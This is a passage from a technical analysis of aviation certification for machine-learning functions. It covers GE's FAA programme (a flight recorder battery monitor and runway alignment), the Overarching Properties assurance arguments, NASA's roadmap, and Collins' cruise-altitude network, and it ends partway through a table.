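The scales for autonomy and hazard should be kept separate, even though systems with more authority can often do more damage. The attitude display from the previous section controls nothing, and a learned version that only presented information would be at 1A, yet the FAA classifies misleading attitude information as catastrophic. Cabin lighting that adjusts itself to the time of day acts without waiting for approval, which makes it 2A if the crew can switch it to manual, but its failure is only an annoyance.

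The grid below combines EASA's levels with four of the five severity classes, leaving out "hazardous" and putting the two lowest classes in one row. Each entry gives a learned function and the failure that determines its row. The severity ratings for the attitude display, the missing warning and the autopilots follow the FAA's classifications for light aeroplanes, and the rating for the battery monitor follows Paul and colleagues. The other entries are illustrative.

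| Severity of failure | Levels 0 and 1: informs or advises | Level 2: acts, and a human can intervene | Level 3: acts with little or no human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Attitude display shows the wrong bank angle in cloud | Autopilot with unlimited authority malfunctions undetected | Pilotless air taxi misjudges its landing and has no backup |
| Major | Warning of an equipment failure does not appear | Autopilot with limited authority over one axis malfunctions undetected | Pilotless air taxi loses its learned route planner, and a conventional backup lands it |
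| Minor or no safety effect | Flight recorder's battery monitor misses a worn battery | Cabin lighting sets the wrong brightness | Small survey drone comes down on a closed, empty test range |

Every corner of the grid is occupied. A function's row determines how strong the evidence must be that it works. Its column determines what the evidence must show about whether people understand the output, whether they can intervene, and what happens if nobody is there. Meeting one requirement fully does not help meet the other. For example, pilots might understand a display's explanations very well and still have no way of knowing that the attitude it shows is wrong.

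Autonomy and severity are separate scales, but a design change can move a function on both. Taking the crew out of the loop can raise the severity of a failure as well as the autonomy, because the crew can no longer correct the failure. For the automatic battery switch in the previous section, the inferred severity rose from major to catastrophic without an independent warning and a manual switch. Without the manual switch, the crew would also be unable to override the system.

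A pilot's formal right to override a system may not make the system's failure any less severe. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute covers the last 50 feet in a little over four seconds. If its learned landing system goes wrong at that height, the pilot may not have enough time to intervene, despite still having what EASA calls "full authority".

EASA treats autonomy and criticality as separate scales. Its 2023 roadmap makes the depth of guidance depend on both the AI level and the criticality of the application, and its present limits on criticality apply to both Level 1 and Level 2. Its timetable, however, follows autonomy, moving from assistance to teaming and then to advanced automation. GE's programme for the FAA instead progressed by hazard, from a function whose failure would be minor to one whose failure would be catastrophic. Paul and colleagues consider that last function,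 runway alignment, in two scenarios with different degrees of autonomy.

A programme can be staged by autonomy level or by hazard, but experience from one kind of staging does not automatically count in the other. A company could spend ten years on Level 1 advisers without producing the evidence required for a catastrophic failure condition. Another could refine its methods on unsupervised drones over empty ground and learn little about how pilots respond to a misleading display. Plotting functions on both axes shows which kind of experience a programme is missing. The programme can also proceed one step at a time, for instance by flying a runway perception system as a display before connecting it to the steering. If trouble appears after the second step, engineers can start by examining the system's new authority over steering.

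## How a programme chooses its functions and their order

GE's programme for the FAA had three phases. Its engineers chose the functions for the first and last phases by scoring several candidates, and safety was only one criterion. The choice also depended on what data and networks already existed, what GE's aviation business was working on and, by the last phase, how publishable the results would be.

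### Five candidates for the first phase

For the first phase, Paul and colleagues used six criteria:

- FAA relevance: whether the function matters to the FAA's work on safe operations in US airspace.
- Fit with GE's business: whether it matches the company's current projects. In 2021, GE had joined a NASA project to develop hybrid-electric powertrains.
- Data pedigree: whether the training data come from a trusted source.
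- Model complexity: whether the network is simple enough to analyse mathematically, yet complex enough to justify using a network at all.
- EASA AI level: the engineers wanted Level 1, where the system only assists people.
- Severity: they wanted a function whose failure would have minor consequences.

The programme had three candidates besides the battery monitor and a perception function. The collision avoidance function uses neural networks in place of the much larger numerical tables in ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn. The control function, from a US Air Force benchmark, steers one spacecraft to dock with another. The propulsion monitor checks an electric propulsion system for developing faults.

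| Candidate | FAA relevance | Fit with GE's business | Data pedigree | Model complexity | EASA AI level | Severity of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery monitor | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Varies |
| Perception | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 or 3 | Varies |
| Collision avoidance | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 or 3 | Major to catastrophic |
| Control | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | Varies |
| Propulsion monitor | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 or 2 | Varies |

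The data pedigree and severity columns did little to separate the candidates. All five scored 9 for data pedigree, even the propulsion monitor, for which the engineers had found few suitable datasets. A high score also does not show whether the data suit the job. The battery data came from NASA but covered only four batteries, which NASA had aged in a laboratory at room temperature. Severity varied by application for every candidate except collision avoidance, so the engineers could make most of the functions low-risk by choosing a harmless application.

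### Why the battery monitor came first

Paul and colleagues chose the battery monitor because it was relevant to the FAA and GE, had data from NASA, and was a Level 1 function that was not critical to safety. But perception and the propulsion monitor had the same top scores for relevance, business fit and data, and the only numerical score that differed among the three was complexity.

The engineers published no totals for this phase, but adding up the scores gives opposite rankings depending on whether complexity counts for or against a candidate. If it counts in a candidate's favour, perception gets 36 points, the propulsion monitor 32 and the battery monitor 28. If it counts against a candidate, so that a 9 becomes a 1 and vice versa, the battery monitor gets 36, the propulsion monitor 32 and perception 28. GE planned to take the three functions in exactly this latter order.

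The case for the battery monitor also drew on two settings. The monitor was relevant to the FAA because of hybrid-electric aircraft, but its severity was low because GE placed it in the flight recorder's backup supply instead.

Perception came last because it was difficult. The engineers called it a high priority because it could make autonomous flight and smaller crews possible, but they also called it very challenging technically.

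### The planned order and the actual one

The propulsion monitor was to come second. It would have been a moderate step up, because a propulsion system has more varied components than a battery. It might also have reached EASA Level 2 if it had given pilots feedback during flight.

GE seems to have skipped this step. In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues do not mention a propulsion monitor, either as completed work or as a candidate for the last phase. They describe their earlier work as a single Level D case and cite a 2024 conference paper, *Assurance of AI/ML-Based Aerospace Systems Using Overarching Properties*. The Overarching Properties are three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving aircraft systems. According to the 2026 report, the earlier work showed that arguments based on these properties were viable for that case. The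 arguments connected features of the network, such as accuracy and robustness, to the hazards of the surrounding system.

The second phase therefore appears to have refined the arguments on a low-criticality function, probably still the battery monitor. An appendix to the 2026 report supports this, because its machine-readable vocabulary for describing system designs still includes battery power, measured voltage and the standard for flight recorder power supplies.

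GE thus went from Level D to Level A without a published case at Level C or B. Level C would have been a useful test, because it adds to Level D the objectives that suit neural networks worst. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C, for selected applications such as reading runway signs. Without the propulsion monitor, the programme also missed a chance to study how pilots use a learned system's advice in flight.

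### How GE chose the last function

For the third phase, Paul and colleagues considered four candidates. Two were the battery monitors for avionics backup power and hybrid-electric propulsion described earlier. The other two were a system that works out an aircraft's position from camera images and the runway alignment system, which they chose. This time they weighted each criterion by its relevance to the project.

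| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Usable at both EASA Level 2 and Level 3 | 9 |
| Existing AI implementation | 9 |
| Complexity of the AI | 9 |
| FAA commercial interest | 9 |
| Publishability | 9 |
| Maturity of existing requirements | 5 |
| Maturity of existing safety analysis | 5 |
| Safety criticality | 1 |
| Maturity of existing verification evidence | 0 |

A candidate's total is the sum of its scores *s*, each multiplied by the weight *w* of the criterion:

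total = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + … + *w₉s₉*.

Safety criticality accounts for less than 2% of the total weight of 56. A one-point lead on publishability counts as much as a nine-point lead on criticality. Runway alignment stood out for its model's complexity, its existing implementation and its publishability.

Complexity was a reason not to choose perception in the first phase, but it later became a reason to choose runway alignment. This change is reasonable because an early trial needs a function that engineers can analyse thoroughly, while a later one should be hard enough to expose weaknesses in the method.

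The low weight for criticality is harder to explain, because the engineers said they needed a function whose failure would have more serious consequences in order to evaluate their arguments properly. Perhaps criticality would not have separated the four candidates much, since a failure of any of them could be catastrophic in some setting. Even so, the scoring did not select runway alignment for its criticality.

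### What it means to assume Level A

Paul and colleagues say they assumed Level A "for the purpose of research", so that they could examine their arguments rigorously. The assumption is plausible because their hazard assessment rated both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic during landing. But the system is hypothetical, and no manufacturer has had to agree the rating with a regulator for a particular aircraft.

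The type of aircraft could change the required assurance level. The public images used to train the network came from a simulated Cessna 208B, a single-engine turboprop that weighs more than 6,000 pounds. Under the FAA's 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes, a function with a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft of that class would typically need Level B rather than Level A.

The assumption was still useful as a stress test. It led the engineers to consider what would happen if a network gave a wrong answer for an ordinary image, so they added redundant cameras and networks.

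We learn much less from it about whether anyone could gather enough evidence for Level A. The engineers gave existing verification evidence a weight of zero, and in their arguments they state what a developer must show without prescribing how. This makes sense for research into the structure of an argument, but a manufacturer would also have to supply the evidence, which is likely to be the harder part for a perception network.

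### NASA's roadmap starts from future services

NASA took a different approach in its roadmap for verifying and validating autonomy, written by Brat and colleagues. Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are right. NASA dates the first version to March 2023 and plans a second. The Center for Autonomy's *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045* describes the roadmap as joint work by NASA, Boeing, Collins, GE and three universities.

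Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, the web page for an event that supported the project, describes the project's aims. The team was to identify the technologies that future air services would need, find where current verification methods and certification standards fall short for them, and propose ways to fill the gaps. It planned to produce a map linking verification needs to technologies and to the services those technologies would make possible. The team expected many services to start with humans in control and become more autonomous over time, partly because they would otherwise not be economically viable.

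Suppose the desired service is automatic landing when an aircraft's pilot collapses. The aircraft might need a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Engineers cannot yet rule out unintended behaviour in such a network, so a method for detecting such behaviour goes on the research list. If pilotless cargo aircraft and air taxis need the same method, it moves up the list.

Planning backwards in this way can put perception near the start, whereas GE put it last. Participants at a more recent workshop, described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), also worked backwards, first considering what the future should look like and then how to get there. Their combined roadmap makes the verification of vision-based perception a focus for the coming years, and they expect it to need a mixture of formal methods, simulation and testing.

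Starting from future services lets researchers begin early on problems that may take a decade to solve. But the priorities then depend on forecasts, and forecasts for autonomous flight have already slipped. Listing gaps also gives researchers no experience of taking a function through certification. GE's approach provides some of that experience, but on functions that may be poor preparation for the ones that matter most.

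The two approaches complement each other, and some of the same people worked on both. Michael Durling led GE's part in the NASA project and co-wrote both GE reports. Srini Mandalapu, the FAA's contact for the first GE report, advised the NASA project.

The FAA's advisers wanted something more immediate. Pham's 2023 briefing, *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, described a "bottom-up" method that begins with specific applications and generalises from them. In a finding included in the briefing, an advisory subcommittee on aircraft safety appreciated the FAA's work with NASA but considered AI and autonomy to be different sets of technologies. Conventional software can fly an autonomous aircraft, for example, while a learned system may only advise a crew.

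The subcommittee wanted to know in what order the FAA would issue guidance for systems of different criticality, for different kinds of training data, and for updates to models already in service. It also asked the FAA to speed up lower-risk applications, because uncertainty about certification was making companies reluctant to put AI into new products. A manufacturer deciding what to build next would find the order of guidance more useful than a vision of 2045. NASA's roadmap is better suited to deciding which research to fund, one of its purposes.

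### What a simple function can leave out

A simple function makes it easier to find out why an assurance method has failed. If the assurance argument for a small battery-monitoring network fails, engineers can examine the network, its few inputs and the data without having to interpret thousands of images.

A programme risks choosing a function that doesn't raise the difficult questions. For the runway system, Paul and colleagues had to revise their arguments to account for how images are processed before they reach the network, define failure for a model that nobody expects to be right every time, and find a way to catch wrong outputs when no human is supervising.

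A battery-monitoring network will also be wrong occasionally, but if the worst result is a flat recorder battery, engineers can accept the error without working out exactly how to classify it.

Collision avoidance might have been a better intermediate step. Paul and colleagues rated its failures from major to catastrophic, but the network takes seven quantities as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories. Its outputs can be compared with the original tables, and other researchers had already verified some of its safety properties. GE could have tested its arguments at high severity without the added difficulty of images, but rejected this function because it did not fit the company's business interests.

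It would not have fully prepared the engineers for runway perception, because nobody has an equivalent table of correct answers for every possible view of a runway. They would also have needed to work on a perception function whose failure has milder consequences, such as reading airport signs, before attempting one whose failure could be catastrophic. However, each extra stage takes time and money, and GE's reports on two functions are almost three years apart.

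Paul and colleagues now suggest applying their approach to functions across the ranges of criticality and autonomy, to find gaps in the logic of their arguments. This would include the middle levels that their own programme skipped.

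## The first stage: monitoring the battery of a flight recorder

A flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, height and control positions for accident investigators, but it stops when the aircraft loses power unless it has a backup supply. *Feasibility of Battery Backup for Flight Recorders* reports that in March 1999 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended giving cockpit voice recorders an independent power source that starts automatically and lasts ten minutes. GE's first function for the FAA was part of a similar supply for the flight data recorder. Paul and colleagues added a monitor to this supply that uses two neural networks to estimate the battery's condition.

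### What the monitor does

All power to the recorder passes through the backup supply, which relays the aircraft's power while it is on. When the voltage drops below 18 volts, the supply switches to its own battery and must keep the recorder running for ten minutes, give or take one. Once aircraft power returns, the supply must be ready to do this again within 15 minutes.

GE's engineers wanted to use neural networks to save money. Charging and discharging wear a battery out, so avoiding unnecessary cycles would mean replacing batteries less often. The networks had to avoid these cycles without interfering with the backup power.

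One network estimates the battery's state of charge, which is the share of a full charge that remains. The other estimates its state of health, which is its present capacity as a share of its capacity when new. Suppose a new cell holds 2 ampere-hours when full and supplies 2 amperes. After 15 minutes it has delivered 0.5 ampere-hours, so its state of charge is 75%. An old cell that holds 1.4 ampere-hours when full has a state of health of 70%. After the same 15 minutes, it has 0.9 ampere-hours left, so its state of charge is about 64%.

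The monitor triggers a recharge when the estimated charge is 30% or less, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points either way, and ends it at 99%, with a tolerance of 1 point. It signals that the battery needs replacing when the estimated health falls below 70%, again with a tolerance of 1 point.

Overestimating the battery's charge matters more than underestimating it. If the charge network gives 45% when the true figure is 20%, the monitor will not recharge the battery, and the recorder may stop early in an emergency. The reverse error only causes an unnecessary recharge. The requirements nevertheless allow the same tolerance in both directions.

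### Two minor failure conditions

Paul and colleagues identified two failure conditions for the supply: it may fail to provide backup power, or it may provide it when the recorder doesn't need it. Either can deprive investigators of data. Both conditions are rated minor in every phase of flight. The rating took little judgement because the FAA's technical standard for these supplies, TSO-C155b, already gives it to both. A missing or wrong estimate from either network could contribute to the loss of backup power, since the battery might then go uncharged or stay in service too long.

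Level D does not call for low-level requirements, so the engineers could require the monitor to order a recharge at 30% without specifying how a network should calculate the percentage from voltages and currents.

### How rules for training data became requirements

The engineers wrote 20 requirements for the whole supply, mostly from published standards for recorder equipment. None of them mentions a neural network, because requirements at that level describe what the supply must do and leave the design open. Below these, the monitor has 29 high-level requirements. Most are conventional, such as those specifying the measurements it receives and the range of each.

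Seven of the 29 requirements are derived, meaning that they follow from the engineers' own design decisions. Two call for the neural networks, and four set rules for the data used to train them. The last adds a simple voltage check. The monitor must request maintenance if the battery falls below 17 volts, whatever the networks estimate.

The engineers added the data requirements late, when they realised while developing the networks that the choice of data would affect whether the monitor met its other requirements. Each network's training data had to run from 0% to 100% of the quantity it estimates, with no gap wider than 0.5%. Data with health values of 71% and 72% but nothing in between would break the rule. A network trained on only part of the range has to extrapolate beyond its examples, and a wide gap within the range may make its estimates less accurate.

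This is a sensible way to bring data into a conventional process, because a reviewer can check a rule about gaps with a short program, without understanding the network. But the rules cover only the quantity that each network estimates, not the measurement conditions. The monitor must work from −15°C to 55°C, and a dataset could contain every level of charge from 0% to 100% without any measurements from a cold battery.

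### The data and the two networks

The training data come from NASA's four laboratory batteries, each a single lithium-ion cell, which NASA aged quickly by repeatedly charging and discharging them. In each cycle, NASA charged a cell at 1.5 amperes until it reached 4.2 volts, then held that voltage until the current had fallen to 20 milliamperes. It then discharged the cell at 2 amperes to a cut-off between 2.2 and 2.7 volts. NASA set some cut-offs lower than the manufacturer recommended to add wear from deep discharge. It stopped when a cell's capacity had fallen from 2 to about 1.4 ampere-hours.

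The networks used these data differently.

| | Health network | Charge network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7: voltage and current at the battery, voltage and current at the load, temperature, time within the cycle, cycle number | 25: five readings over time of the same voltages, currents and temperature |
| Correct answers for training | Measured capacity divided by the manufacturer's figure for a new cell | Calculated by adding up the current that had flowed since the start of the discharge |
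| Cells used for development | 3 | 1 |
| Cells held out for testing | 1 | 3 |

The engineers required data for the health network to cover health values from 0% to 100%, but NASA's data stopped at about 70%, the threshold at which the monitor must signal that the battery needs replacing. A network trained on these cells therefore has good examples of usable batteries but almost none of batteries that should already have been replaced.

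Paul and colleagues show the accuracy of both networks only in graphs of the estimate drawn over the true value. They give no error figures, so readers cannot tell whether the health network stayed within 1 point or the charge network within 3. The engineers took the software further than many research projects do by converting the networks to C code automatically and running preliminary tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

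### What one held-out cell can show

Engineers test a network on a cell held out of training to find out whether it has learned something about batteries in general or has only memorised the training cells. A close match on the held-out cell is evidence against memorisation. But all measurements from one cell share its quirks, so the strength of the evidence that the network will work on other cells depends on the number of cells rather than the number of measurements.

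Suppose the network would exceed its tolerance on a fraction *p* of all cells of this type. The probability that *n* randomly chosen cells all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A network that fails on 95% of cells has a 5% chance of passing a test on one cell. At the usual 95% confidence, one success therefore rules out only networks that fail on more than 95% of cells. Three successes lower that limit to 63%. Engineers would need 29 cells without a failure to lower it to 10%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

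Even with more cells from the same laboratory, the health network could rely too heavily on the cycle number, which it receives as an input. NASA aged all four cells by much the same routine, so the cycle number alone is a good guide to their health, and a network that did so could still do well on the held-out cell. A recorder's backup battery may sit charged for months and age with few cycles, so such a network could rate a worn battery as nearly new.

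The recorder's battery also differs from the single cells in NASA's records. Four full cells in series, at 4.2 volts each, give 16.8 volts, which is below the monitor's 17-volt limit, so the battery would need at least five. Differences between the cells would affect how the whole battery behaves, and NASA's records don't include data on that effect.

GE's engineers needed a realistic network on which to try out a new kind of safety argument, so these weaknesses matter less than they would if GE had been trying to sell the monitor. Imperfect data can even be useful in such a trial, because a sound argument should expose the data's flaws.

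### The three Overarching Properties

For the networks, Paul and colleagues based their argument on the Overarching Properties, which come from an effort to condense the many objectives of existing aviation standards into a few general ones. The FAA started it with a workshop in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three properties that a working group from government and industry eventually agreed on:

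- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. The desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need, including what regulations and the safety assessment demand. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of it.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to that record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
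- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, which means no effect that compromises the safety assessment.

For the fuel lamp described earlier, Intent means that a warning at 200 kilograms with an engine running meets the crew's needs. Correctness means that the lamp lights in those conditions. Innocuity means that anything else in the program, such as a leftover test routine, is harmless.

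The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. It tried criteria for the product and criteria for the developer's process, but case studies by a European research project found deficiencies in both. The group therefore published the properties without criteria and turned to explicit arguments, in which a developer gives reasons to believe a product has each property.

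Holloway illustrates this logic with a thought experiment about a perfect oracle called Quinn. If Quinn confirmed that a product had all three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing how anyone had built it, provided that the three properties were sufficient for safety. Nobody has such an oracle, so regulators still need to look at how developers work. Holloway also acknowledges that the properties are only assumed to be sufficient, and that nobody has conclusively demonstrated it. An argument based on them can therefore fail because the product lacks one of the properties, or because the list is incomplete and a product with all three is still unsafe.

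### Hybrid certification

GE applied the new arguments to only part of the backup supply, following a hybrid approach that Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*. The approach keeps the existing standards wherever they work well and uses arguments from the Overarching Properties only for the parts that the standards handle badly. Daw, Beecher and colleagues developed it for a drone that avoids collisions using a mathematical model of its own movement.

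In GE's power supply, the conventional standards, ARP4754A and DO-178C, cover everything except two components, each made up of a network and an input conditioner that keeps abnormal values from reaching the network. Paul and colleagues add that a conventional standard should also cover the integration of these components with the rest of the software. Otherwise a mistake at the boundary between the two methods could go unnoticed, for example if one side supplied a current in milliamperes and the other read it as amperes.

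According to Daw and colleagues, an existing standard contains an implicit argument that experts have already accepted, so officials need only check that the developer did the required work. For the parts that use the new arguments, the hybrid approach also requires officials to judge whether the argument itself is sound. The developer submits a planned argument with the usual software certification plan, and officials raise objections until both sides agree. At the end of the project, the developer submits the final argument with its evidence, and officials can object again.

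This gives developers freedom to use new technology, but it requires officials with the time and skill to find flaws in an unfamiliar argument. Daw and colleagues recognise that a different style of argument from every applicant could overwhelm the authorities. They suggest a library of approved argument patterns and limits on where developers may use the properties.

### The argument for the charge network

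Paul and colleagues wrote a general argument for each property, then applied it to the charge network. Each argument states a claim, a reason for believing it, and the premises the reason depends on. The table lists the premises and the evidence the engineers proposed for a Level D system. Qualification data are for the final check of the finished component and are separate from the data developers use to build the network.

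| Property | Premise | Proposed evidence at Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements address every relevant constraint from the stakeholders | Review of the requirements |
| Intent | There is a way to verify the requirements | Review of the qualification plan |
| Intent | The development data contain no malicious examples | None; premise left out |
| Intent | The design deals with abnormal inputs | Review of the requirements and design |
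| Correctness | The developers trained the network on the intended data | None; premise left out |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | Review of the data |
| Correctness | The component meets the constraints in its requirements (two premises) | Test results |
| Correctness | The component handles abnormal inputs correctly | Robustness tests |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure mode of the component that could have an unacceptable impact | Review of the component's safety assessment |
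| Innocuity | The requirements mitigate all those failure modes | Review of the requirements |

The engineers left out two premises because they compared training data to low-level requirements, which Level D developers do not have to review. This is a weak use of the comparison, because it excuses developers from inspecting the one part of a learned system that people can inspect. The four derived requirements still apply to the data, so a reviewer would look for gaps but not for examples someone had tampered with.

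The argument for Innocuity was the hardest to construct, because nobody can identify the parts of a neural network that its requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue indirectly, in a way they compare to a proof by contradiction. They reason that if the safety assessment lists every harmful failure mode, the requirements guard against all of them, and the component meets its requirements, then no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

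For example, the list should include a charge estimate that is far too high. The monitor might then leave the battery uncharged, but once the battery fell below 17 volts, the voltage check would call for maintenance. The check does not depend on the network and works whatever caused the error.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that someone has identified every harmful failure mode and that the component meets its requirements under all foreseeable conditions. Engineers can test only some of those conditions, so the procedure can miss a rare and dangerous response to an untested input. Paul and colleagues call the argument an ad hoc solution for as long as nobody can separate the required parts of a network from the rest.

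### Which premises had evidence behind them

In 2023, GE proposed evidence for the nine remaining premises but did not complete the reviews and tests needed to produce it. The engineers had the requirements, the system-level hazard assessment, the trained networks and graphs of the networks' accuracy. A review of that material would have exposed problems with several premises.

One is the premise about abnormal inputs. The monitor must report a failure if the battery's voltage, current or temperature is out of range. The requirements also give ranges for the voltage and current at the load, which the charge network uses, but do not state what should happen outside them. The permitted ranges are also far wider than those in the data. The monitor accepts any voltage from 0 to 40, but NASA's cells stayed between about 2.2 and 4.2 volts, so the range check would pass many values unlike anything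 the networks had trained on. Paul and colleagues themselves concluded that the design should never leave a decision to a network when an input lies outside its training data, but the listed limits don't prevent this.

Another premise is that the qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions. The engineers conceded that this may be impossible to guarantee when conditions vary continuously, because no dataset can contain every temperature and current. The data for this monitor fell much further short, because NASA ran the cells at room temperature, according to the fuller of GE's two descriptions of the tests.

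The requirements also contain a mistake that a careful review should catch. The supply has one signal to show that it is free of faults and a second to show that it is powering the recorder. The requirement for when to send the "No Fault" signal names the second signal instead.

GE continued this work in a further report for the FAA and in its 2024 conference paper. According to *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025), GE established Innocuity for the health network but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data were not representative enough.

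This outcome does not fit the 2023 argument, in which Innocuity depends on Correctness. The engineers must have found another way to support Innocuity, perhaps through protections outside the network. If an independent check catches every dangerous estimate, the network can be wrong without doing harm. That would be a good basis for a recorder battery, but we would learn more about the protections than about the network.

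Paul and colleagues wrote in 2026 that their earlier arguments had sufficiently considered all safety risks. This is compatible with Daw and Holloway's account if GE is referring to the structure of the argument and Daw and Holloway to the evidence for it. Approval requires all three properties, and by Daw and Holloway's account the health network had only one. Holloway cautions that failing to show a property does not prove a product unsafe, but a regulator should not approve it without further information. GE therefore did not complete the case for its network, even though this was the lowest stage with any software objectives.

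Daw and Holloway see this as a strength of the method, because it exposed gaps in the assurance. They are right that a method that never rejects anything is useless. But an engineer who compared the training rules with NASA's records would also have noticed that the health values stopped at 70%. The arguments added a place to record the problem and a reason for it to block approval.

### What GE's engineers learned

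In their 2023 reflections, Paul and colleagues reported that the arguments had changed how they designed the monitor. In conventional Level D work, developers write requirements and then review them against the safety assessment. Under the Innocuity argument, the engineers spent more effort on the ways a network in particular can fail, which led to extra protections and more derived requirements.

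They also wanted to rely less on DO-178C. They had chosen the Overarching Properties because DO-178C does not suit neural networks, but they still used DO-178C to decide which premises a Level D system needs. An independent method would need its own explanation of why a premise matters at one level and not at another.

The engineers thought it seemed feasible to extend the approach to higher levels, but the battery monitor provides little support for this. Developers can meet the Level D objectives for a learned system by conventional means, so the new arguments were not strictly necessary here. At levels where developers must check low-level requirements, the arguments would also need the two premises about development data that the engineers left out. The engineers got no practice in supporting those premises from the battery monitor.

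GE also hoped that other projects could reuse its general arguments. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three other learned systems in aviation: a runway landing guide, a collision avoidance network and an engine monitor. They found some common ground, but the strategies for showing assurance differed with the technology and its use. A new project may therefore be able to copy the outline of GE's argument, but will need most of its own evidence.

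### Misunderstandings about the Overarching Properties

Daw and Holloway correct five misconceptions about the properties, including the idea that they introduce fundamentally new concepts. Existing standards already aim for products that have the right specification, meet it and do nothing harmful beyond it. The properties express those aims without prescribing particular techniques.

Some critics consider the properties too abstract to be practical. Daw and Holloway answer with a list of case studies that includes drones, code generators, several learned systems and the battery monitor. The list shows that engineers can build detailed arguments from the properties. It is weaker evidence that the arguments work in certification, since it includes GE's monitor with two of the three properties incomplete.

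The properties also apply outside aviation. Daw and Holloway find only four passages in the official description that are specific to aircraft, such as the definition of a failure condition, and they identify the same three aims in standards for cars, railways and medical devices.

The fourth misconception, that the properties are compatible with checklists, matters more for learned systems. Under a conventional standard, the developer and the regulator negotiate how to meet objectives the industry has already agreed on. With the Overarching Properties, the developer also has to propose the objectives and defend them. Checking a different network against GE's 11 premises would not be enough, because those premises may not be the right ones for it.

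Intent, Correctness and Innocuity are distinct from familiar qualities of a system, such as robustness. A very robust network may still not do what anyone needs, but robustness features in the argument for each property. Suppose that a small error in a temperature reading must not change the charge estimate by more than 1 point. That requirement is part of Intent, and tests that confirm it are evidence of Correctness. Innocuity concerns what happens when the temperature goes beyond anything the engineers tested.

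Daw and Holloway also warn against automating these arguments too early. GE drew its arguments as diagrams, with each claim connected to the premises beneath it, and planned to have software generate such diagrams from a database. It was developing this database, the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit, under a US defence research programme. GE's engineers entered the monitor's requirements and hazards, rewriting each in a restricted form of English that a computer can process and linking requirements to the hazards they mitigate. A user can then search for every requirement that guards against loss of backup power.

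The database could save a lot of clerical work on a large project, but a link between two items does not show that their contents agree. In GE's written requirements, the supply starts a recharge when the charge is below 30%. In the machine-readable version the threshold is 35%, while the linked requirement for the monitor still has 30%. The conversion also introduced an error in the rule about gaps in the health data, which now repeats the rule about the range of the data. A search for missing links would catch neither error, and a diagram generated from these entries would look complete.

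When a technology has no agreed means of compliance, Daw and Holloway want developers and regulators to work through the arguments by hand first, looking for gaps and counterarguments that could defeat them. They expect automation to become useful once people know from experience what a good argument contains.

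## Other low-criticality functions put through certification methods

GE had no product to certify, so the FAA never had to decide whether the evidence for its battery monitor was good enough. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, took a learned function to the FAA called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins have agreed in writing how Collins can show that the function meets the rules. Researchers have also tried certification methods on other functions, including one at Level C.

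### Why Collins started with cruise altitude

The most economical altitude for an aircraft depends on factors such as its weight, the wind and the air temperature. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins finds it with a small neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Aircraft computers are modest by current standards. For example, GE's latest flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference talk for Collins, Kirov lists saving computing resources as one reason to use machine learning on aircraft, along with more autonomy and less work for pilots.

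The network gave pilots nothing new. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said on a panel that the company had started small and that the goal was to test the certification path itself.

Collins deliberately chose a Level D function. The network only makes recommendations, and the pilot always decides whether to follow them, so a poor suggestion should mostly just waste fuel. This let Collins and the FAA concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the function an EASA level, but it fits 1B because it helps the pilot choose a course of action.

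The choice also lets engineers measure the network's errors directly, because the older algorithm can calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they want. Recommended Cruise Level is therefore a good test of the certification paperwork for a neural network, but it avoids the problem of specifying what a perception network should do.

### What Collins and the FAA agreed

Collins began with a three-part white paper. The first part described the network's design and intended use, including its operating conditions. The second covered the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. The third gave test results to show that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

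Ford said that Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. They recorded the outcome in issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which sets out an agreed means of compliance for the network. The FAA uses issue papers to settle unusual certification questions for a particular project. This one applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment, so Collins can use it for more than one type of product.

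Bezzecchi and colleagues omit the issue paper's detailed evidence but list six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA has described to industry in technical meetings. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the finished system meets them. The right-hand column of the table applies the characteristics to cruise altitude with invented examples.

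| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for a cruise-altitude network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data | The suggestion is within 500 feet of the altitude in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its intended operating conditions and outside them | The network never suggests an altitude the aircraft cannot reach, and gives no suggestion if the stated weight is impossible |
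| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | The average error on new flights stays below 300 feet |
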